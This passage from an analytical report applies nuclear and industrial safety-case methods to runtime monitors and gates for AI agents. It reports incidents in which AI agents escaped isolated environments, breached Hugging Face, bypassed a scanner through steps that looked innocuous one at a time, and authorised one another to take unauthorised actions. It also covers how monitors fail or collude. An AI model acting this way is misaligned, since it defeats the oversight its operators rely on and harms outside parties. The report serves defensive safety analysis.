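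The timeline should include restarting after an intervention as a separate entry. ONR says a safety system should not reset itself when the reading returns to an acceptable range. Staff should reset it manually under proper controls, and the system should keep a record of what triggered it. Otherwise the plant may return to the same fault before anyone knows the cause.

The July incident shows that a manual restart is not enough. Early that month, heavy agent activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team opened an incident, fixed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet. Another internal team had already seen an agent communicating through the unauthorised channel in late May, and cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know how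 significant this was. OpenAI is now setting clearer rules for escalating concerns and for who can stop a run or approve its restart.

### Whether the layer acts in time

A layer can monitor the right thing in the right place and still act too late. It is fast enough if detection, decision and stopping together take less time than the harm takes to develop. Detection time includes any wait before the next inspection. The analyst has to measure both times from the same event, and should compare the layer's slowest credible response with the fastest credible harm. ONR expects evidence of response time and of the margin between the layer's performance and what the fault analysis assumes.

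A gate checks a command before it runs, so it can protect even a table that the database would delete in under a second. An alarm helps only if staff can act before the harm occurs, so the safety case needs a definition of when that is. Suppose an agent is copying two terabytes of customer data at 100 megabytes a second, which takes about five and a half hours. If staff need an hour to stop it, 360 gigabytes will already have gone. That is soon enough if the harm is defined as losing the whole database, but too late if it is defined as losing any customer's record.

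By the same calculation, OpenAI's monitoring has a longer response time than its alert times alone suggest. NDTV Profit reports that for frontier training and internal Codex traffic, an AI reviewer inspects an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards inspections at least every 30 minutes. Until then, one long turn could delay detection considerably. With a 30-minute interval, a breach just after an inspection would go uninspected for half an hour. A high-priority alert typically reaches staff within another 15 minutes, and they then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The total is 75 minutes, not counting the reviewer's running time or the time needed to stop the agent. Some critical alerts pause the workload automatically, which removes the largest human delay.

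OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, gives times for two real incidents. In one, in September, a model in a live training run gained internet access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to NDTV Profit, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today reports that the training run was still under way at that point. According to The Tribune, OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

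The other figures come from a replay of the July incident, in which OpenAI ran its strengthened monitors on the recorded activity. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first crossed the boundary of their test environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. In the actual incident, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents regained internet access on 8 July and first accessed Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The security alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came on 19 July, eight days after that breach.

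These are the developer's own figures, and Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. A replay also differs from a live demand because recorded agents cannot change their behaviour in response to the monitor, and no one has to decide whether to interrupt an expensive run. In August, OpenAI said it had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved. If those improvements carried over into the October system, the replay tested the monitors on a case their designers already knew.

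The missing decision matters because it was a weak point in the actual events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert about suspicious agent activity on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to agents using an unauthorised channel and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI believes the alert in the replay would have given its responders time to interrupt the agents. That is plausible, but it assumes the people on duty would have decided better than their colleagues did in June.

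The September incident is stronger evidence, since the breach was real and a person responded. It is still only one demand, and the published times end at the start of the review. A safety case would also need the time when the agent lost access.

The July figures also depend on which harm is counted. The margin of more than 30 hours is measured to the breach of Hugging Face. The margin before the first harm to an outsider was shorter, because on 9 July an agent had already taken control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. An alert that came only once the Hugging Face intrusion was under way would have left even less time, because the agents carried out much of that intrusion within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

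Other attacks may be much faster. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* reports security specialist David Kennedy's claim that a group of AI agents stole a company's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes, and that the company noticed about four and a half hours later. Nobody has independently verified the account. If it is accurate, a response as quick as OpenAI's in September would have begun after the attack was over, and only a control that blocked actions automatically could have helped.

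### Limits of checks on single actions

Many controls on AI agents intervene before an action happens, which avoids having to stop it in time once it has started. They block forbidden actions and require the user's approval for sensitive ones. However, such a check may have too little information to detect the harm.

Some harm is spread over many steps. If the database gate refuses any command that deletes more than 100 records, an agent could still empty a table of a million records with 10,000 permitted commands. A running total would catch this, but only because the steps are alike. OpenAI describes a harder case, in which a scanner blocked its long-running model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then bypassed the scanner through steps that could look acceptable individually. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the session as a whole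 and can pause it for the user to examine.

A monitor that follows one agent may miss harm that several agents cause together. In the July incident, agents on separate tasks shared discoveries and continued one another's work. One agent might find a password and another might use it, so neither agent's record would contain the whole intrusion. The reviewer should ask whether the layer can connect events across sessions.

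Actions that cannot be undone call for a check beforehand. After the model posted its benchmark results on GitHub, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. An agent's owner can sort its possible actions by whether they can be undone, and require the layer to block or hold those that can't, such as publishing a document or sending money. An alert afterwards may be enough for changes that staff can reverse.

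Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on context that the check lacks. Posting the results on GitHub complied with the benchmark's instructions and was wrong only because the user had said to post them nowhere but Slack. A check that received the proposed post without the user's instruction would have had no basis for refusing it. Approvals have the same problem. During the July incident, one agent recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A layer has to establish who gave an approval and whether they had the authority to do so.

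Supplying all this context makes the layer more complex, which makes ONR's limits on credit harder to avoid. One solution is to use a simple gate for a short list of irreversible actions and a context-aware monitor for the rest. The gate can get more credit for the hazards on its list, but none for other hazards.

Published measurements do not yet show how much such monitors cover. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 only on text, which is a poor substitute for actions. OpenAI reports that its action reviewer would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions in the July recordings, but does not give the proportion. To test the monitor that reviews whole sessions, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and the company judged all the misses to be of low severity, but it again gave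 no rate. It also cautioned that the model might not repeat the same misbehaviour, so a harmless rerun does not prove that a safeguard worked.

A reviewer assessing the layer's coverage should count one of those misses as a failure on demand, even though its outcome was mild. The model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, but the layer did nothing to stop it.

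The count should also depend on when the monitor raised its flag. Suppose engineers replay 200 harmful sessions and the monitor flags 180 of them, but 60 of those flags come only after the irreversible step. The monitor recognised 90% of the harmful sessions but could have prevented the harm in at most 60%, so the engineers can claim only the lower figure in the safety case.

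## Judging whether the layer is independent of the system it guards

A layer is independent of a fault in the system it guards if the cause of that fault cannot also disable the layer. Without this independence, a layer can fail when it is needed, even if it covers every hazard and acts in time. For example, a gate on a second server in the same building is independent of a crash on the agent's server, but not of a power cut to the building. The reviewer therefore has to check each entry in the fault schedule for a path from the fault's cause to the layer.

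### What the layer and the guarded system may share

Most of these paths run through something the layer and the guarded system share. For the gate on the database agent, they might include the following.

| What they share | How one cause could defeat both | What the owner could show |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors or inputs | A wrong session label leads the agent to delete live data and the gate to allow it | The gate gets the server's identity from the connection |
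| Hardware | The agent's program uses up the server's memory and the gate crashes | The gate runs on its own machine |
| Power and other services | A cooling failure shuts down the room that houses both | Separate supplies, or a test in which the gate loses power and the database refuses all commands |
| Software | The same code library misreads an unusual command on both sides | An inventory of every library and firmware version in each |
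| Credentials | The agent holds a password that can edit the gate's rules | A list of the accounts that can change the gate, with proof that the agent can use none of them |
| Designers | One team thinks overwriting is harmless, and builds both the agent and the gate | Separate teams, with a specification that starts from the harm |
| Management | The manager responsible for the agent's launch date also controls the gate's settings | A separate reporting line for the gate's owner |

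Configuration diagrams show shared equipment but not shared people, so the reviewer has to ask separately whether the layer and the system it guards have the same designers or managers. Credentials also need more attention for an AI agent than for a reactor, because an agent with a difficult task, unlike a reactor, might look for the password to its own control layer.

### What a shared part does to credit

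Under the no-credit rule that ONR gives its inspectors, the licensee has to show that any link between the layer and the fault cannot stop the layer from working. The typical case is a safety system that is part of the control system whose failure starts the fault, so one breakdown could both cause the accident and remove the protection. Good test results don't help, because engineers normally test the layer in working order, which doesn't show whether it will still work when the fault occurs.

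ONR expects evidence that a protective system is independent of, and invulnerable to, the fault and "any cause of any fault" that it is supposed to act against. Including causes widens the search considerably. The database agent's fault schedule included deleting tables to recover from a failed update. Suppose the update failed because a disk was full, and the gate writes its log to the same disk. If the gate allows commands whenever it cannot write to its log, the full disk both prompts the deletion and lets it through, even though the agent has done nothing to the gate.

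The owner could give the gate its own disk. Or the owner could keep the shared disk, make the gate refuse every command it cannot log, and demonstrate this by filling the disk during a test. The dependency would remain, but it could no longer stop the protection from working. ONR accepts similar reasoning for services such as power, where a licensee can do without separate supplies if the safety system is shown to fail safe when it loses them. The drawback is that a full disk would now also block legitimate work.

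If the shared part does not help cause the fault, the sharing is less serious, and ONR's limit for the layer is of the order of 0.1. The reviewer therefore has to know which faults the shared part can cause before deciding which limit applies.

### The EPR reactor

Regulators applied these tests in public to the EPR, a pressurised water reactor from the French company Areva. According to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*, the Finnish regulator, STUK, first raised questions in December 2008. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose nuclear directorate later became ONR, set out its concerns in April 2009, and the French regulator, ASN, sent questions that October.

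The regulators HSE, ASN and STUK reasoned in their *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) that a safety system that protects against the failure of a control system should not fail along with it. The original EPR design did not comply, because the two kinds of system had a very high degree of complex interconnection. Areva pointed out that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety. The regulators had not described a particular accident, but they did not need to, because the rule puts the burden of proof on the designer.

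HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), a letter to Areva and the French electricity company EDF, which were jointly seeking approval for the UK version, sets out the detailed objections. The main protection system ran on a computer platform called Teleperm XS and its backup on SPPA-T2000, both originally developed by the same company. Less critical systems could send instructions to the protection system, such as signals permitting or withholding an action, although the usual UK practice was to let data flow only outwards from a safety system. The reactor's control and limitation system also ran on Teleperm XS, so a flaw in that platform might upset the reactor and disable its main protection at the same time.

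HSE was also sceptical of the figures. EDF and Areva claimed a pfd of 0.00001 for the protection system and 0.0001 for the backup, which multiply to one in a billion. The equivalent claim for the most frequent faults at the Sizewell B reactor was one in ten million, and there the second system used magnetic logic hardware instead of a computer. EDF and Areva could not simply adopt more modest figures, because their own sensitivity study suggested that credible values would push the plant's estimated risk close to or past HSE's limits.

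They changed the design instead. ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) records that they agreed to one-way communication from the protection system to less critical systems, with a separate justification for any exception. They also agreed to add displays and manual controls of the highest safety class, and a hardware backup, the Non-Computerised Safety System, to protect the reactor if both computer platforms failed completely. The reliability claims changed as follows.

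| System | Original pfd claim | Revised pfd claim |
|---|---|---|
| Protection system on Teleperm XS | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Backup on SPPA-T2000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Non-computerised backup | None | 0.001 |

The revised figures still multiply to one in a billion. The hardware backup provides the risk reduction that EDF and Areva could no longer claim for the computers, and a software fault cannot directly affect it. But multiplying the figures is valid only if all three systems fail independently, so ONR asked EDF and Areva to justify each figure alone and in combination. It would not agree to safety-related construction until the companies had resolved this and other outstanding issues.

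EDF and Areva compared the two computer platforms in detail and found that, despite their different product names, they shared hardware and software components, according to ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013). The companies planned to replace firmware in Teleperm XS and a communications chip in SPPA-T2000, and to stop using another chip. They also graded how separate the people working on the two systems were. At the lowest level of separation, the systems had different designers. At the next, they had different engineering management teams that did not communicate directly, though both teams could belong to the same company.

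Power and ventilation also linked the systems. All the electronics needed cooling, and a separate review of how power and ventilation could fail led to significant changes to both, which required new control systems. ONR closed the issue in 2013 but left much of the evidence for the detailed design stage. For example, the reliability figures for the hardware backup came from existing modules that the supplier still had to develop further. The 0.001 figure was therefore a design target at that point, with no test results from the actual equipment.

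These problems occurred in more than one design. *Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process* (Jones, Moscrop and colleagues) lists faults that reactor designers often left out of their analyses, including the common failure of essential support systems and a spurious software failure that affects several redundant channels at once.

In its current guide, ONR expects that where the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of them is computer-based, another will be non-computer-based. ONR treats chips that engineers configure with programming languages in the same way as software, so moving the backup from a processor to such a chip would probably not meet this expectation.

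Regulators from China, Finland, France, Sweden and the UK later agreed that backups are an effective addition to the EPR, provided that they don't make the whole arrangement too complex to maintain. *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), from MDEP, a programme for joint reviews of new reactors, explains this condition. In operating experience, common-cause faults have come mainly from incorrect maintenance or calibration and less often from design, so each added system creates more opportunities for these faults.

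### American and process-industry rules

Under General Design Criterion 24 of the US federal reactor regulations, protection and control systems may share equipment if enough protection remains when any single shared component fails. Suppose a reactor has four temperature sensors and shuts down when any two read high, and the control system also uses one of them. That sensor sticks at a low reading, so the control system raises the power. Three working sensors remain, and the reactor will still shut down if one of those fails too. If it had started with only three sensors, the same two failures would leave one, and the reactor would not shut down.

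IEEE 603, an engineering standard that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written into its regulations, requires independence between redundant parts of a safety system, between the safety system and the effects of the accident, and between the safety system and all other systems. If a single event can both make the control system create a dangerous condition and disable the main protective channels, the standard calls for other channels or equipment that the event cannot affect. ONR would give the disabled channels no credit, so the designer needs different protection under either approach.

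The two countries differ more over software. Under the NRC's Branch Technical Position 7-19, reviewers assume that a hidden design defect disables the digital protection system during each accident in the plant's analysis. The applicant must show that the consequences would be acceptable or provide a diverse means of protection, which need not be safety grade if its quality is high enough. The applicant can also argue that reviewers should discount the defect because the system has enough internal diversity or is simple enough to test thoroughly. In 2023 the commissioners also allowed applicants to make a case based on the risk the defect poses.

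ONR's method depends on what probability of failure on demand can be justified for the software, whereas the American method starts by assuming that the software fails. That assumption is useful for an AI monitor whose reliability nobody can estimate well. A reviewer can suppose that the monitor approves everything for a week and ask what harm the agent could then do. If that harm would be intolerable, the safety case needs something else that would stop it, however well the monitor scored in tests.

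The standard IEC 61511 covers automatic safety systems in the chemical, oil and gas industries. It bars a device from serving both the safety system and ordinary control if the device's failure would create a demand on the safety system, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. A company may count a protective function inside the ordinary control system as a layer, but may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for it (a pfd of 0.1). When the control system causes the demand, the 2016 edition allows at most one such layer, which must be separate from the part that failed. This is less strict than ONR's starting point of no credit, but the company still has to show that the layer is separate.

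### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Two copies of the layer can fail from the same cause even if both are separate from the system they guard. For example, both trip breakers at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to open in 1983 after poor maintenance. Engineers often represent these shared failures with the beta factor, the fraction of one copy's failures that come from causes affecting every copy.

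Suppose the database owner installs two identical gates on separate machines, each with a pfd of 0.01. If they failed independently, both would fail on one demand in 10,000, which is ten times better than the 0.001 that the owner needs. Now suppose that beta is 0.1:

- Common causes disable both gates with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
- Both gates fail separately with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
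- The pair's pfd is the sum, about 0.0011, which narrowly misses the target.

A third copy would make the probability of all copies failing separately negligible, but it would not reduce the 0.001 probability that they fail together from a shared cause. Reducing beta, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, to 0.05 would help more, because the pair's probability of failure on demand (pfd) would fall to about 0.0006.

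IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has a method for choosing beta that scores factors such as physical separation, diversity and maintenance procedures. It gives values from about 0.005 to 0.1 for hardware. But two copies of an ordinary program with the same design fault will both fail on an input that triggers it, so for such faults beta is close to 1 and the second copy adds almost no protection. ONR expects a reliability analysis to justify its choice of beta, and a reviewer should be suspicious of a hardware value in an argument about software.

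### Programs by separate authors

A natural remedy is to have different people write the copies. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written this way fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

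Six of the programs never failed, and the average one failed on about 0.07% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two inputs. Some programmers had made the same mistake without any contact with each other. For instance, several assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is wrong at the limits of a computer's precision.

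For a safety case, the most useful figure is how much adding a second program reduces failures. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that an average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. The second program therefore reduced failures about fiftyfold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than a thousandfold.

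*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained why programs might fail together even if their developers never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on any hard input, and no program fails on an easy one. Each program then has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million demands. Because both face the same hard inputs, they fail together on 1% of those inputs, or once in 10,000 demands.

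The experiment led to a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who had pioneered the use of separately written versions of a program, and his colleagues objected that it did not follow their method. They thought the development process was too loose and the acceptance tests too weak, and argued that stricter controls would have removed many of the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested the assumption that versions fail independently, not whether several versions are better than one.

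Both positions are reasonable. Student programs from the 1980s cannot supply a beta factor for a modern system, and better methods may well reduce shared faults. But after this experiment, the fact that different people wrote two programs is not enough to justify multiplying their failure rates. The safety case has to include evidence about how often the programs fail together.

### One AI model checking another

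Many runtime control layers for AI agents use a second language model to judge the first one's actions. The two models may come from different companies, but their developers probably trained them on much of the same text with similar methods, so the same cases may be hard for both.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions: Hugging Face's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. The errors of 20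 models that rated how well résumés matched job descriptions were also highly correlated.

Changing the supplier helped only a little. On Helm, two models from the same developer agreed on errors about two percentage points more often than two from different developers, after Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect. Their regression implies that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. For one pair, from Google and the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Both models were wrong on about 22% of all the questions, so if one had marked the other's answers, it would have approved nearly all of those mistakes.

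Goel and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They devised a measure of model similarity that adjusts for the agreement expected when two models are both accurate, and that accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

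The main reason not to read these figures directly as failure rates for a monitor is that answering exam questions is different from spotting a harmful command. Random choice is also a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In addition, the answer keys contain mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in the set used by Helm have errors. Two models that both give the right answer to a wrongly marked question would count as sharing a mistake, which would especially inflate the agreement between the most accurate models.

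The studies show that a safety case needs to establish how often a monitor misses harmful actions by the particular model it guards, not just the monitor's general accuracy. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the harmful commands that human testers write, but only 70% of those that the agent produces by mistake in realistic work. If the hazard is the agent's own mistakes, the monitor's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.3, not 0.05. Kim and colleagues likewise advise that when a model is used as a judge, its error rates should be calibrated for each pair of models against known correct answers.

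A weaker monitor may share fewer errors with the agent, but if it is much less capable, it might block a lot of legitimate work, and staff would then be tempted to switch it off. Each judge in the judging experiments made a similar mistake. It marked an answer wrong whenever it did not know the right one, so it underrated models more accurate than itself. It also overrated less accurate models, particularly those from its own developer or family.

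Giving the monitor different information from the agent may make it more independent than choosing a different supplier would. If a misleading file name fools the agent, a monitor from another supplier that sees only that file name could easily make the same mistake.

Two models could also fail together because they cooperate. This is a particular concern when the monitor is a copy of the agent, since a model that intended to cause harm might recognise its own work and let it pass. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) studied this arrangement in *AI Control*, with one model writing programs and a copy checking them for sabotage. As one countermeasure, they planted known sabotage among the programs, so that a monitor that covered for its copy would risk exposing itself. Statistics about honest mistakes cannot show whether the models would cooperate, so a safety case needs a separate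 argument about that.

### A checker that is not an AI model

A permission rule or a network block shares no training data with the agent, and the agent cannot get past it by persuasion. If it is simple, engineers can also analyse every possible outcome. It could therefore back up an AI monitor in the way that the hardware system backs up the EPR's computers.

A simple gate can still depend on the system it guards. The gate that relied on the agent's session label contained no AI, but it failed on six of 20 demands because it shared an input with the agent. A gate may also share a server, a password or a manager with the agent. If the owner used the guarded model to write the gate's code, the gate's design isn't independent either, and a person or an unrelated tool should check the code against the hazard.

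The main drawback of a simple gate is that it cannot catch every kind of destructive command. A fixed rule can block every command that deletes a table, but it cannot distinguish an update that corrects a customer's address from one that replaces it with nonsense. Suppose 16 of the agent's 20 destructive commands a year delete tables and the other four overwrite records. A simple gate with a pfd of 0.001 would let through 0.016 deletions a year, just within the owner's limit of 0.02. Only an AI monitor would check the four overwrites, and with a pfd of 0.3 it would let through 1.2 a year. A second AI monitor might miss the same overwrites as the first. The owner could instead keep every earlier version of each record where the agent cannot reach it, so that an overwrite no longer destroys anything.

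## Showing that operators cannot switch the layer off or go round it

Even a layer that is independent of every fault in the guarded system does nothing if somebody has turned it off. Operators, meaning anyone who runs the guarded system day to day, may have understandable reasons to turn it off. Many safety cases therefore claim that operators cannot disable the layer, and a reviewer has to ask for evidence of this claim like any other.

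The database gate may let through at most one destructive command in a thousand, so even short interruptions matter. If such commands arrive evenly through the year, a gate that otherwise works perfectly reaches that limit after being off for nine hours in a year. During the two-week data migration, when the agent proposes ten of its 20 destructive commands for the year, 40 minutes would be enough. Staff are also most likely to find the gate obstructive during the migration.

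### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, sets out the classic test for a mechanism that nobody can bypass. It describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data or another resource. The mechanism that implements the monitor must meet three requirements: the system must always invoke it, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely.

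The database gate fails the requirement to be always invoked if an administrator can connect directly to the database. The owner can configure the database to accept connections only from the gate, then test this by trying to connect directly with every account. The gate fails the tamper-proof requirement if the administrator can edit its rules or stop its program. The requirement that the gate be small makes the other two easier to establish, because a reviewer can read a few hundred lines of code and look for a forgotten maintenance password.

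A language model used as a monitor is far too large for analysts to verify, but they can verify a small program that the monitor's owner puts in front of the agent's tools. This program sends every action to the monitor and blocks the action if no verdict comes back. The safety case can then claim that operators cannot skip the monitor, but it needs other evidence that nobody can manipulate the monitor into giving a wrong verdict.

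Evaluators apply similar tests under the Common Criteria, an international standard for assessing the security of IT products. Its ADV_ARC requirement obliges the developer to describe the product's security architecture and explain how the product starts up securely, keeps untrusted programs apart, protects itself from tampering and prevents bypass. To test for bypass, the evaluator checks whether each of the product's interfaces could give access to something protected without triggering the security function. A product that checks permissions when users open files would fail if another interface let them read the raw disk.

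The evaluator compares the developer's explanation with the interface specification, the design, the user guidance and, if necessary, the source code. A separate requirement covers penetration tests. The result applies to the product when it is set up as the guidance directs, so a certificate for the gate's software would be little help if every engineer had the administrator's password.

### Permitted ways of suspending protection

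Few layers can run for years without being taken out of service, because engineers have to repair and test them and some legitimate work is impossible while they are active. ONR therefore distinguishes six functions that people often confuse.

| Term | ONR's meaning | Example with the database gate |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Automatically prevents an action until safe conditions exist | The gate refuses a deletion until there is a backup |
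| Permissive | Does the same job as an interlock, sometimes with complex logic | The gate checks the backup, the work order and the time of day together |
| Veto | Temporarily suspends a function for planned work, using built-in equipment | An engineer puts the gate in maintenance mode |
| Inhibit | Has the same effect as a veto, but applies automatically in certain conditions | The gate stops checking when the database is in test mode |
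| Bypass | Routes the signal around a piece of equipment | Commands go straight to the database while engineers repair the gate |
| Override | Lets a person prevent an automatic action | An administrator forces through a command that the gate has refused |

Sites use these words inconsistently, and what one plant calls a veto another may call a bypass, so the reviewer should ask what each switch does. Interlocks and permissives provide protection, while the other four can remove it. An inhibit is easy to miss because it can take effect without anyone deciding to use it at the time. For example, if the gate misclassifies the live database as being in test mode, it stops checking even though nobody has touched a switch.

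ONR wants the means of suspending protection to be engineered into the system, not improvised by staff with jumper leads (short wires that connect two points in a circuit). Unique keys can reduce the chance of disabling the wrong function. The system should alert staff when protection is suspended and keep them aware of it. Inhibits, vetoes and bypasses should last for the shortest possible time, and the equipment should enforce a maximum where practicable. This limit also guards against a bypass being left in place after maintenance. ONR suggests an independent check by someone with the authority to halt the proposed action.

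Staff should never be able to veto more than one complete channel, and each channel should have its own veto. A single veto at the final actuator, such as the breaker that shuts the plant down, would defeat every channel at once. ONR also rules out a veto that leaves a system needing agreement from all its remaining channels. Suppose a trip system has three channels, acts when any two agree, and has a pfd of 0.01 for each channel. If failures are independent, the system's pfd is about 0.0003. If a veto holds one channel in the "no trip" state, both of the others must work, and the pfd rises to about 0.02. Holding the channel in the "trip" state would reduce the pfd to 0.0001, because either of the others could then shut the plant down, but a false reading from either one would also shut it down.

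ONR worries most about overrides, because they depend on a person judging the situation correctly, often in an emergency. Its starting position is that safety systems should not include them, and that nobody should ever be able to override a system that shuts a reactor down or keeps it shut down. Staff should be able to override cooling, or a system that prevents a radioactive release, only if there is no other way to avoid something worse. Interlocks should block the override when it would be dangerous, and the override should affect only the functions that staff need to stop.

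A reviewer can use these rules to test the database gate. An engineer could put the gate in maintenance mode, wait for the time limit to expire and confirm that it blocks commands again. A second person could try to start maintenance mode without approval.

### Why people defeat machine guards

The rules cover the switches that designers provide, but operators also find their own ways round a control. The evidence of how often this happens is unusually good for machine guards. For example, a worker can defeat a guard by taping down the switch that stops a saw when someone opens the cover.

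*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports a German study for HVBG, the federation of statutory accident insurers, that used two questionnaires. In the short one, safety inspectors and engineers at the insurers' training centres estimated how often people in metalworking companies tampered with guards. For the longer one, the insurers' technical staff recorded the details when they found a defeated device during an inspection and asked the machine's operators for their views.

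*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports 940 responses to a short questionnaire and 202 cases from a longer one. On average, the experts estimated that people had defeated 14% of protective devices permanently and another 23% temporarily. Operators rated the added danger from tampering much lower than inspectors did. Some machines had modes that nobody could use without defeating a guard, and a poor view of the work was another important reason for tampering. Asked when tampering was necessary, respondents named setting up a machine 372 times and automatic running 143 times.

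The combined figure of 37% is an average of expert opinions, and nobody counted defeated devices in a random sample of factories. Lüken and colleagues apply the figure to protective devices, but the insurers' announcement, from DGUV, applies it to machines, and one machine may have several devices. The figure should not go into another industry's safety case as a failure rate. But if even the 14% is roughly right, a metalworking guard chosen at random would have a pfd of at least 0.14, however reliable its electronics.

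Temporary tampering can remove most of a guard's value. If workers defeat the guard for 2% of the year in order to reach inside the machine, most of the demands on it will come during that 2%.

Tampering was still common in a later survey, conducted between 2019 and 2022, which drew 839 responses. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports the survey's estimates that workers tamper with more than a quarter of machines and that this causes about 10,000 injuries a year. Management mostly tolerated it. The organisers recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, according to DGUV, so people who already cared about tampering may have been more likely to answer. The difference between the surveys is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

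Stronger locks leave workers with the same reason to break them. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) attributes much tampering to machines, including newer ones, that have no safe way to perform set-up, adjustment or fault-finding. Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocking guards, designers consider whether the guard allows each task in each operating mode, and what a worker would gain by defeating it. They should then remove or reduce the incentive, for example by adding a set-up mode in which the machine runs slowly with the guard open. If an incentive remains, the standard calls for obstacles such as hidden switches, coded actuators that a magnet or piece of metal cannot imitate, and monitoring that detects a switch that never changes state.

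The owner of the database gate could list the jobs staff do during a migration and time them with the gate on and off. If the gate adds three hours to a routine job, somebody will eventually look for a way round it. A supervised migration mode that lets staff delete tables only after the gate has confirmed a backup would give them less reason to bypass the gate.

### Putting control in other hands

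Another approach is to take the controls away from the people who gain by weakening them. US financial regulation does this when customers trade through a broker's connection to an exchange. Some brokers used to let customers' orders reach the exchange unchecked, a practice called naked access. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition.

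The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may buy the software from another company, but only from one that is independent of the customer. After due diligence, it may allocate specific regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer, but it may not allocate the credit and capital limits. A trader who wants a higher limit therefore has to persuade someone else to raise it.

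Exclusive control does not guarantee that the controls work, as the SEC's October 2013 order against the brokerage Knight Capital shows. On 1 August 2012, Knight introduced new code in its order router, the program that sent orders to the market. A technician had failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and the change reactivated an old function on that server. While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

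The erroneous orders bypassed Knight's controls without anyone switching off a safeguard. The controls checked orders before they reached the router, but the router created the erroneous orders after those checks. The SEC found no adequate control on orders leaving the router, such as comparing them with the orders that had entered it. An account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not set up the limit to block further orders. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated the old function there too.

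Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. The case supports placing a control immediately before the irreversible step, so that no software after the control can create new actions. It also shows that a company with exclusive control of a system may lack a quick and reliable way to stop it.

### When nobody can overrule the layer

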